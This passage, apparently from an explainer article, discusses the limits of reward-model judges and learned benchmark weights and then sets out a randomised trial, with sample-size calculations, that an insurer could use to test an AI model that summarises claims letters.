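Learned weights worked much better than equal ones, so the ordinary average lost useful information. But the "judges" are reward models, programs trained to predict people's or GPT-4's ratings, and they scored answers to 541 test prompts. No users chose between these models. The judges' results for helpfulness also differ widely, and with the second judge the learned weights hardly beat the best single task. An evaluator would need to know whose idea of helpfulness a judge reflects before using it to rebuild a benchmark.

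The method also needs a lot of data. Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for good results. Twenty well-chosen models could be enough, but the researchers chose them using information an evaluator wouldn't have in advance. No company will ask its staff to compare 1,000 models. A leaderboard with millions of votes might be able to use the method, though developers could then train for the questions with the largest weights.

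### A small workplace trial

A company can learn more about its own work from a small trial than from any of these studies. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a simple first step of picking tasks that someone does regularly, having a model do them, grading the results, and repeating this as models improve. The insurer could try the new model on 20 recent claims letters and grade its summaries by the standard it sets for new staff. If handlers would have to rewrite nearly all the summaries, the insurer doesn't need to test further.

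If the summaries look promising, the insurer can run a randomised trial with ten handlers.

1. Each handler takes six letters a day from the normal queue for 20 working days, which makes 1,200 letters.
2. Before the handler opens a letter, a spreadsheet assigns it at random to one of three methods: no model, the old model or the new model. Handlers do every letter they receive, so they can't hold back the ones they would hate to do unaided, as METR's developers did.
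3. The handlers use the same product and settings that they would use after the trial.
4. The insurer records the time from opening the letter to approving the summary, including all checking and corrections.
5. A colleague who doesn't know which method the handler used looks for missing or wrong facts in the final summary.

Comparing the new model with the old one shows whether the gain on the insurer's tests carried over to the handlers' work. The letters written without a model show whether either version is worth using. The insurer can also ask the handlers for their opinions, but these shouldn't replace timing the work, since the developers in METR's study thought they were working faster when they were actually slower.

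The number of letters depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ minutes between two methods, each method needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

letters, where σ is the standard deviation of the time per letter. If letters vary by 10 minutes and the insurer cares about a saving of two, n is 392, so 400 letters per method are enough. To detect a saving of one minute, it would need four times as many.

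Mistakes are harder to measure because they are rarer. With 400 letters per method, the trial would probably detect a fall in the share of faulty summaries from 8% to 3%. It could easily miss a fall from 8% to 5%, because detecting that would take more than 1,000 letters per method. If one kind of mistake is very serious, such as a wrong payment, someone should read every case of it.

The insurer should choose one or two subgroups before the trial starts, perhaps new staff and handwritten letters, and treat their results as rough. A four-week trial also can't show whether handlers lose skill. To test this, the insurer could give half its handlers the model six months before the rest, and have everyone summarise the same 20 letters unaided at the start and end of that period. With only ten people, this would reveal only a large decline.

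Before anyone sees the results, the insurer should write down how much time the new model must save to justify its price and how many extra mistakes would rule it out. It should also keep 100 of the graded letters so it can rerun them in an afternoon if the vendor changes the product.
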